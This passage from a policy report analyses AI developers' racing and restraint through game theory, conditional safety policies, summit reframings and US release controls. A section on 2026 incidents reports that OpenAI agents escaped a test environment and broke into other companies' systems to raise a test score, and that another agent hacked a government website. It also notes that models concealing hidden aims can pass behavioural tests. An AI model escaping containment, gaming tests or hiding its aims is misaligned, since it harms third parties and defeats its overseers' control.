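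The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. People who opened with Unsafe also chose it more often later.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. Even the response to rivals shrank by more than half, and just missed significance, when the analysis allowed for lasting differences between pairs. The researchers describe these patterns as exploratory and warn that they do not establish cause and effect.

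The risk in this game was also private, so a player who feared a setback could avoid it by losing the race. At 90% risk, the better strategy was to stay half a step behind an unsafe rival. Losing the race would not protect a company from a catastrophe that a rival causes. Fear of shared harm may therefore do even less to make companies careful on their own.

### Company promises that depend on rivals

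Some companies have adopted policies that resemble this tit-for-tat. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). That version described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put those safeguards in place in time. In December 2025, METR had counted version 2.2 among the frameworks with conditions for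 halting development.

In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cannot commit to the second list alone, it explains, but it makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
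| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can | One competitor without such arguments is enough to release Anthropic |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic does not promise to delay |

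A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay therefore do not cover less advanced models, even dangerous ones. They also leave out the situation that worries people most, in which several companies reach this level around the same time and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises do not cover.

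Like the game with six firms, the second promise depends on every competitor meeting the standard, so modest doubts about each one could add up to serious doubt that they all do. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It publishes its own risk reports and plans to have outsiders review them, partly because it hopes competitors will offer similar evidence.

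### How such clauses protect restraint and how they spread racing

A promise to hold back only while a rival does can make restraint much less risky. In the assurance game, a company that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If it could see the rival's move immediately and start racing too, it would get 2 instead. Restraint would then be worth 4p + 2(1 − p), compared with 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, where p is the probability that the rival holds back, so restraint would be the better choice at any p above zero. If the company noticed late and recovered only half of the loss, it would get 1, and restraint would be the better choice only if p were above 1/2, which is still lower than the original threshold of 2/3.

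The protection depends on starting from restraint. If every company promised strong safeguards only once all the others had them, each could wait for the rest. They would all be keeping their word whether everyone had strong safeguards or nobody did, so the promises would reproduce the assurance game. A promise that took effect as soon as every company had signed it, like the deals in Han and colleagues' model, would avoid this because companies can see a signature much more easily than a safeguard.

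The same clauses can also turn one defection into many. Suppose each of six firms has a 5% chance per year of racing for reasons of its own, such as a new chief executive or a shortage of money. If the promises are unconditional and the other firms keep them, an average of 0.3 firms race each year. If every firm's promise lapses as soon as any rival races, there is a 26% chance that at least one firm starts and all six end up racing, which raises the average to about 1.6. A false report that a firm had started racing could have the same effect.

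Looser triggers make a general race much less likely. If the promises lapsed only after two firms had raced on their own, the chance of a general race would fall to about 3%. But a firm that tolerates one racer has to accept the resulting losses, which may be too large if the racer is its closest rival.

OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's would limit the damage but not stop it. If a rival halved its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to slightly above that level. Any other company with a similar clause could follow, so the least careful developer would determine roughly how far everyone's protections fell. OpenAI's promise to announce the change makes its conduct easier to check, but the announcement would also publicly signal to every other developer that standards were falling.

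### The companies' reasons and their critics

Anthropic mainly argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast development moved. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

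Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether Anthropic had abandoned a promise. One side pointed out that people who wrote about such policies early on had discussed escape clauses and expected progress to come mainly through government action. A commenter replied that the same writing also included a promise of delays "if needed", and that it would be odd to read this as meaning only if other developers delayed too. Anthropic's new policy supports the commenter's reading, since it describes the old policy as a commitment to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same."

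Whether the change was wise depends partly on which game the companies are in. In a two-company assurance game, an unconditional promise would be enough to produce restraint if the rival believed it. If the promise is conditional, the rival also has to worry about what Anthropic will conclude about everybody else. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would exploit an unconditional promise, and a conditional one at least limits the loss. A board member told critics that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but that flexibility also makes the company harder for its rivals to predict.

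The revision is some of the best evidence that expectations about rivals affect what a leading developer will promise. It mainly shows the effect of losing confidence in rivals, since Anthropic weakened its commitments because it expected others not to keep pace. But the company may have wanted more freedom for commercial reasons and found its competitors a convenient explanation. The six-week delay in November did not depend on competitors' safeguards, so Anthropic can act more cautiously than its conditional promises require.

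In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He has more faith in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

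This could work well for safeguards that are cheap to copy, the kind Anthropic's third promise covers. But delaying a model costs a company that follows as much as the company that went first. A rival might adopt a better filter to attract a few engineers but refuse to delay a model and lose six weeks of sales.

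## Government withdrawal and changes of frame

A company whose restraint depends on its rivals' restraint also has to watch governments, because they can make rivals more or less likely to hold back. From February 2025, several governments that had backed the early summits changed course, through withdrawal or reframing. Withdrawal means a party stops endorsing the conduct it used to expect of developers. Reframing means a meeting or institution continues, but with a name and aims that point to different conduct.

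### What each should do to expectations

Government withdrawal can change companies' payoffs as well as their forecasts. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, suppose the companies think there is a 50% chance of a future law that would fine any company that races 3. The expected fine of 1.5 makes mutual restraint stable. If the government then rules out the law, the expected fine falls to zero and only racing is stable, however much the companies trust each other.

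In the assurance game, withdrawal works through what companies expect. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back only if their government favours restraint, and puts the chance of that at 80%. A government that favours restraint stays silent about it at 30% of summits and speaks against it at 2%. One that does not favour it stays silent at 50% and speaks against it at 40%. A's estimate then becomes

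- after silence: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 71%
- after a speech against restraint: (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 17%

A needs more than 67%, so it still holds back after the silence but races after the speech. These figures are invented, but a speech attacking a policy is generally stronger evidence of lost support than silence, because governments leave things out of speeches for many reasons and rarely attack a policy they support. A public reversal is also common knowledge, so even if A dismisses the speech as posturing, it knows that B heard it and may take it seriously.

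A government's reversal does less damage if everybody already expected it, or if the country has no frontier developers. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), a *TIME* report, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little development in China, and concludes that other countries have hardly any leverage. By the same reasoning, a reversal by the United States matters far more than one by most other countries.

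Reframing a summit should have a weaker and slower effect than a government's withdrawal. A summit about investment gives developers no new reason to think that their rivals will race. But it takes the place of one where they might have promised restraint in front of one another, and it sets no date by which rivals must show a safety plan. Reframing is also ambiguous, because a summit's name and its work can change independently.

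### The Paris summit and two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". According to the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

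Vance also argued against restraint. The day before, his French hosts had let him hold a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, who fought in the American Revolution. Vance compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones, and said that to "hold ourselves back" would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. A developer could conclude that the US government would not make it slow down, and would object if the EU tried to.

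Near the end of the speech, however, Vance said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft by authoritarian governments. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had come to Paris partly for a side event on security, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that these passages encouraged him, though other parts of the speech worried him. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the address as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

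The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that did sign, including China. The American government gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

Britain made almost the opposite complaint. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

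Close observers disagreed about what Britain's refusal to sign meant. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reads it as a possible sign that Britain wanted to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking group Full Fact told the BBC that it put Britain's credibility on safe AI at risk. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed it, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. A developer who saw only the headlines would have learned that Britain, the host of the first summit, and the United States, the home of most frontier companies, had both refused to sign, and could easily have assumed they shared a motive. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused.

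The refusals probably mattered less than the speech, because signing the statement did not require restraint. Signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, and called for AI that is accessible, trustworthy and sustainable. At Seoul, governments had planned to have shared risk thresholds ready by this summit, but the BBC's summary of the statement mentions none. A company could not have learned from a government's signature whether its rivals would withhold a dangerous model.

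### New names for the institutes

Three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that his country's institute was dropping "safety" from its name. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he described the change as a logical next step. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute was dropping the word too. The international network followed in December, and the trade press reported it as the latest body to do so (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*).

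| Before | After | Stated purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute, 14 February 2025 | To focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech |
| AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), 3 June 2025 | To be industry's main contact for voluntary testing, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation |
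| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | To reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |

Britain offers the clearest example of a reframing that left most of the work in place. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In the same UK government announcement, Amodei said Anthropic would keep working closely with the institute on evaluating models. The announcement did not list loss of control over AI among the risks. But ten days later a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would test both open and closed models (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

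The institute did gain a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which the AI Now Institute criticised as a turn towards military uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). How outsiders interpret a reframing can also affect expectations. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) cited the new name as evidence that other nations were following Vance's lead. Kyle instead told a parliamentary committee by letter that the name better reflects the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025, in *Letter AI Security Institute*).

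The American change went further. CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers but would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A limit that stops a model before it can do a new kind of harm has to rest partly on risks nobody has demonstrated yet. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told CAISI to assess foreign competitors' systems and to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. These instructions would make it hard for CAISI to persuade Chinese or European developers that it was a neutral mediator.

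Commentators in the United States disagreed about what the renaming of the AI Safety Institute meant. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission would continue under the new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk to speed and global competition. Both could be right, because the government can keep testing models while its purpose changes from deciding whether to hold a model back to helping it sell.

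The network's new name was the mildest of the three changes. The UK government presented measurement as a way to build public trust and so encourage adoption. The network had never recommended restraint to developers, so they lost little they could have relied on when it dropped "safety" from its name.

### New Delhi

A year after Paris, the summit in New Delhi drew hundreds of thousands of visitors and was partly a trade fair. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits changed from a conversation about existential risk at Bletchley to a multilateral exercise centred on AI's real-world impact. The Indian minister responsible said that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States and China both endorsed it.

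The Delhi declaration, reproduced in full in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), shows how far the subject had moved away from safety. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises a collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone can use. The rest concerns access, skills, science, energy and economic growth.

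Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026). He approved of the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic", saying that too many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear. His doubt is some evidence that the reframing was shallow, although he wanted it to go further and may have judged it by that standard.

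Kratsios also argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches the companies already in the lead and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. This argument deserves consideration from people who favour restraint, because a freeze at today's capabilities would preserve the leaders' advantage. But under the Seoul commitments, each company was to withhold only models that were too dangerous, and the commitments applied to the leaders first.

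The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven companies that also made promises in New Delhi, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. A company could do both while racing its rivals to develop AI. The promise on testing also left companies "flexibility" over their evaluation methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

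Perrigo found no overt mention in these commitments of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. A lack of concern at the meeting is unlikely to explain the omission. Altman told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that delegates discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". The developers' public statements about danger led to no joint text on what any of them would do.

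The meeting was also a poor place to learn about Chinese developers' intentions, because it fell in the week of the Chinese New Year and China was "all but absent". The Chinese government did endorse the declaration.

### Whether companies held back less afterwards

If the turn away from safety undermined restraint, companies should have shown less of it after February 2025, and in several cases they did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report about six weeks after the Paris summit, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic made its promises to pause depend on competitors.

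Anthropic's revision is the most plausibly linked to the American withdrawal, because its chief executive had suggested that slowing down would require regulators' involvement. By then the US government had made clear that it wanted less regulation and no global governance. A company that had hoped for rules binding all its competitors had good reason to expect less of them.

The disclosure failures are weaker evidence, because companies had fallen short of their Bletchley and White House promises before Vance spoke. Nobody has compared similar releases before and after Paris to see whether reporting slowed.

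Other conduct hardly changed. Ten of the original 16 Seoul signatories had a safety framework at the time of the summit, and ten had one that December. The simplest explanation is that the deadline had passed and nobody had set another. Weaker pressure from the United States may have contributed, but it explains the pattern less well, because only two of the six companies without a framework, IBM and Inflection AI, were American. The others were in France, South Korea, the Emirates and China, where an American vice president's views on regulation should have mattered less.

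Outside testing of frontier models grew without a matching increase in assurance. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, note that the British institute and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, expanded their voluntary access to models before release. They argue that summits and institutes moved away from verifying catastrophic risks over the same period. They also doubt that behavioral tests can show that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals such aims during a test leaves the same record as one that has none.

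Companies also kept withholding models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and delayed a release by six weeks in November, long after the US government had stopped asking for international restraint. These decisions fit the view that developers hold back mainly when a model would cause them trouble, whatever governments or rivals say.

The withdrawal could have done only limited harm to existing restraint, since there is no record of a company holding back a model because a summit had made it trust its rivals. The larger loss may be that governments did not agree on common thresholds in Paris, which was the natural place to do so. Conduct after the summit can't show whether they could have reached such an agreement.

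### Other causes of the shift

The summit's change of theme had begun before the American withdrawal, so Washington did not cause it, though it probably made the change harder to reverse. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to safety as its themes in May 2024, and before Vance arrived in Paris, policy researchers had warned that the French agenda was too broad. The French organisers wanted the meeting to attract investment to Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), and France came away with commitments of more than €109 billion. DW reported that Macron defended regulation in his closing address but also favoured cutting red tape.

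The US election is better treated as the origin of the withdrawal than as a rival explanation. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's executive order on AI, so from November 2024 developers could foresee most of what Vance would say. His speech therefore changed their estimates less than a surprising one would have. Its main effect may have been to make the new policy common knowledge, since every developer learned at the same time that its rivals knew the policy too.

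DeepSeek's new model had shaken American technology shares two weeks before the summit. *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, linked the model to Vance's warnings about hostile foreign powers, though he did not name China. A strong new competitor can end restraint without any change in government policy. In the earlier game with six firms, a firm that is 95% sure that each of its five rivals will hold back is 77% sure that all of them will, so it holds back too. If a sixth rival that has promised nothing appears, and the firm gives it an even chance of holding back, the firm's confidence that all six will hold back falls to 39%, and it races.

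Investment in AI grew enormously over the same period. In Paris, Vance cited an estimate that AI spending would reach about $700 billion in 2028, with more than half of it in the United States. A year later, Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies alone planned to spend nearly that much on infrastructure in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the increase is clear. A company that has borrowed to build data centres loses more for every month its best model earns nothing, so delay becomes costlier even if the company's view of its rivals stays the same.

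Leaders may also have changed their minds about the danger. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) scored 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 on how far each treated technology as the best answer to social problems. Such claims became more common after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, though the texts also became more polarised. This suggests that part of the change in tone came before the first summit. But the sample is small, and executives who are raising money may write more optimistically than they feel.

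Seth and Sankarapu conclude that each name change "has an independent cause", although all of them shift the focus away from testing for catastrophic risks. This seems right for the summits' themes. It is harder to believe for the national institutes, because Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech and the United States renamed its own less than four months after it. But timing is the only evidence that the speech influenced Britain, and the British government denies that it was following Washington when it refused to sign.

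### What the new frames may have gained

Treating AI risks as a matter of security may keep states more firmly committed to addressing them than treating them as a matter of safety did. Governments already have intelligence agencies, export controls and criminal law for dealing with security threats, and they are used to compelling companies to act on security grounds. The British institute formed working ties with the interior and defence ministries, which last longer than a summit declaration. Rival governments can also agree that hacking and biological weapons are dangers without first agreeing on whether AI might escape human control.

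This frame is a weak basis for restraint because it mostly concerns who has a dangerous model, rather than whether anyone should build or release one yet. A government can guard its companies' models from theft, test them for hacking skills and still urge the companies to go faster. A state that sees a rival's AI as a threat has an extra reason to stay ahead. States are more likely to face an assurance game when they share a fear of accidents, and a prisoner's dilemma when they fear each other.

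The wider summits are arguably more legitimate. Bletchley was closed, and far fewer countries endorsed its declaration than the one in New Delhi. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have adopted a slogan about welfare and happiness for all, and that she liked that it made those aims respectable. Countries that see some benefit from the process might be more willing to support limits on the most dangerous models later.

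The United States also endorsed the New Delhi text, after refusing to endorse the one in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a hint that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report at the summit, so the shared account of the danger remained despite the change of theme. However, the United States gave up nothing by endorsing a text that contains no limits, and Kratsios rejected global governance the same week. His speech was more useful than the endorsement to a rival trying to predict what American companies would do.

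### National control in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to control model releases itself. In April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, which prompted an executive order on 2 June. The order created a "voluntary" arrangement in which the government previews certain models before any other outsider sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

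Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to make the company suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the government cited national security and a disputed flaw that might let users bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans.

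Two weeks later OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation was voluntary "in name only". In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such models but did not publish it.

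This is much better evidence of a changed release than anything the summits have produced. OpenAI had a release date and a plan, the government intervened, and the public got the model about two weeks later than it otherwise would have. A company that cannot release a model without approval gains little by rushing it out, and it knows that its American rivals face the same obstacle, so the mechanism did not depend on trust. In the terms used earlier, a government with this power can impose a penalty above 2, which makes restraint the best choice even in a prisoner's dilemma.

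The power has serious limits as a source of restraint, though. The export-control directive restricted who could use Anthropic's models but did not stop the company from developing the next one. The threshold is secret, so it can't serve as a focal point, and developers can't use it to predict when a rival will have to wait. Approval also depends on officials' discretion. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label it a "supply chain risk", and the Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. A company that expects such favouritism will work on its relations with the White House and not necessarily on its safeguards.

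The same think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any role for Congress or the courts. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law. Published criteria would let companies anticipate one another's delays as well as their own.

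National control may make racing more likely abroad. A Chinese developer has no promise that the US government will hold back the models it previews, and may suspect that American agencies will use them first. Allies also have reason to worry, because the June directive showed that they could lose access to a leading model overnight. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting Chinese ones that anyone can download. If any of those projects reached the frontier, American companies would face more rivals whose conduct Washington could neither control nor vouch for.

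## Moving from racing to restraint: shocks and competing proposals

A government can order a company to delay a model, but only if the company is within its jurisdiction. Other developers who are racing because their rivals are racing need a reason to slow down at about the same time. Several events in 2026 could have provided one: a security incident in July, a petition by AI workers a week later, and agreements in Washington and Paris. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly debating what a common limit on AI should measure.

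### Three ways out of a race

Mutual racing is an equilibrium, so it continues until something changes what companies believe about the payoffs, what they expect of one another, or how many of them are already holding back.

Suppose that both companies in the assurance game are racing, and each sees only a 10% chance that the other will hold back. Restraint requires 67%. Then an accident convinces them that racing is more dangerous than they thought. How much this helps depends on who pays for the danger. Let d be a cost that both bear if either one races, and p the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is better if

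4p − d(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p) − d, which simplifies to p > 2/(3 + d).

When p is 10%, d would have to be above 17, more than four times the value of mutual restraint. But if racing imposes a loss c on the racing company alone, restraint is better once p > (2 − c)/3, so at 10% c only has to be above 1.7. An accident that brings lawsuits and lost customers to the developer responsible can therefore do as much to end a race as a shared danger ten times as large.

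A public event can instead change what each company expects the other to do. But an announcement that raised the probability each company assigns to the other's restraint from 10% to 50% would not change either company's behavior, so a series of meetings could make real progress for years and still look useless.

With more than two firms, a few can start holding back and others can follow. Suppose six firms differ in how many others they need to see holding back before they join in. A needs none, B needs one, C and D need three each, E needs four and F needs five. A holds back and B follows, but C and D each see only two firms holding back, so they keep racing. If C and D agree to hold back together, each sees the three others it needs, and E and then F follow. A pact between two firms in the middle of the group is therefore enough to get all six to hold back. The most cautious firms don't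 need a pact, because they would have held back anyway. Such a pact fails if a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, because each firm then needs to see all five others holding back.

### When rivals prefer different limits

Companies that all want restraint may still disagree about the kind, as when the leader preferred a freeze and the follower preferred a higher common ceiling. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. If the two companies choose different limits, neither limit holds and they keep racing.

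| | B adopts the freeze | B adopts the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the freeze** | 5, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A adopts the ceiling** | 2, 2 | 4, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each company insists on its favourite limit with probability 3/5 and otherwise gives way. They then match only 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 3.2, less than the 4 it would get from matching on its less favoured limit. Trust doesn't solve this, because A can be sure that B wants restraint and still hold out for the freeze. The companies might do better to bargain over a limit between their two proposals.

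There were many proposals by late 2026. The strictest was a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A developer that favoured one of these proposals would not necessarily accept the other.

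### The July break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

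The incident was evidence of a shared danger, but it also hurt OpenAI, which paused some of its training and faces a class-action lawsuit in California. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the lawsuit alongside a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Other developers could see that the same might happen to them. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledged that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. By the calculation above, this kind of harm to a developer is a more promising route out of a race than evidence of a shared danger. But it gives a company a reason to contain its agents better, which it can do without slowing down.

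Beliefs about the danger seem to have changed too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, wrote that before the break-ins he would have called it premature to force developers to slow down, but that afterwards he thought the situation was at or near a critical point (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A second case emerged in September, when OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing (Euronews, *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development*, 2026).

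The July incident also showed how little outsiders can learn from a company's own limits. Several experts believed that the incident might have reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework, but Nolan found that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Rivals knew that the agents had broken into other companies and that OpenAI had paused some training, but they couldn't tell whether it had done so because of the limit.

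### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

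*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a saved copy of the first day's list, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan. According to figures reproduced by Mowshowitz, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

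This looks more like common knowledge among developers than anything the summits produced. Many of the people who decide how fast the models advance signed the same text, and their names appeared on one public list that everyone at rival firms could read.

The statement is good evidence that its signatories would prefer joint pacing to a race that got out of hand. That preference became common knowledge, but a willingness to hold back did not. The preference counts against the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where both firms simply prefer to race. Like the executives' appeal to Sunak before Bletchley, the statement doesn't settle whether the firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Asking for tools that could expose cheating is somewhat more credible than promising restraint, since a company that planned to cheat would lose if the tools worked. But the companies gave up nothing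 by asking in July, and the tools did not exist.

The wording also let each signatory imagine a different trigger for slowing down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean fixing today's escapes from test environments or refusing to build machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many signatures, which is probably right. Still, a developer at one company could not learn from the list what would make a signatory at another agree to slow down, and OpenAI's endorsement said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

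Pachocki went further in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay in which he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His claim includes his own employer and implies a vague time limit.

Competition law is one practical obstacle. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, mentioned antitrust problems among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. This may help explain why the signatories addressed their statement to Washington, while the state lawmakers wanted the companies to reach an agreement among themselves.

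### Washington, Paris and Shenzhen

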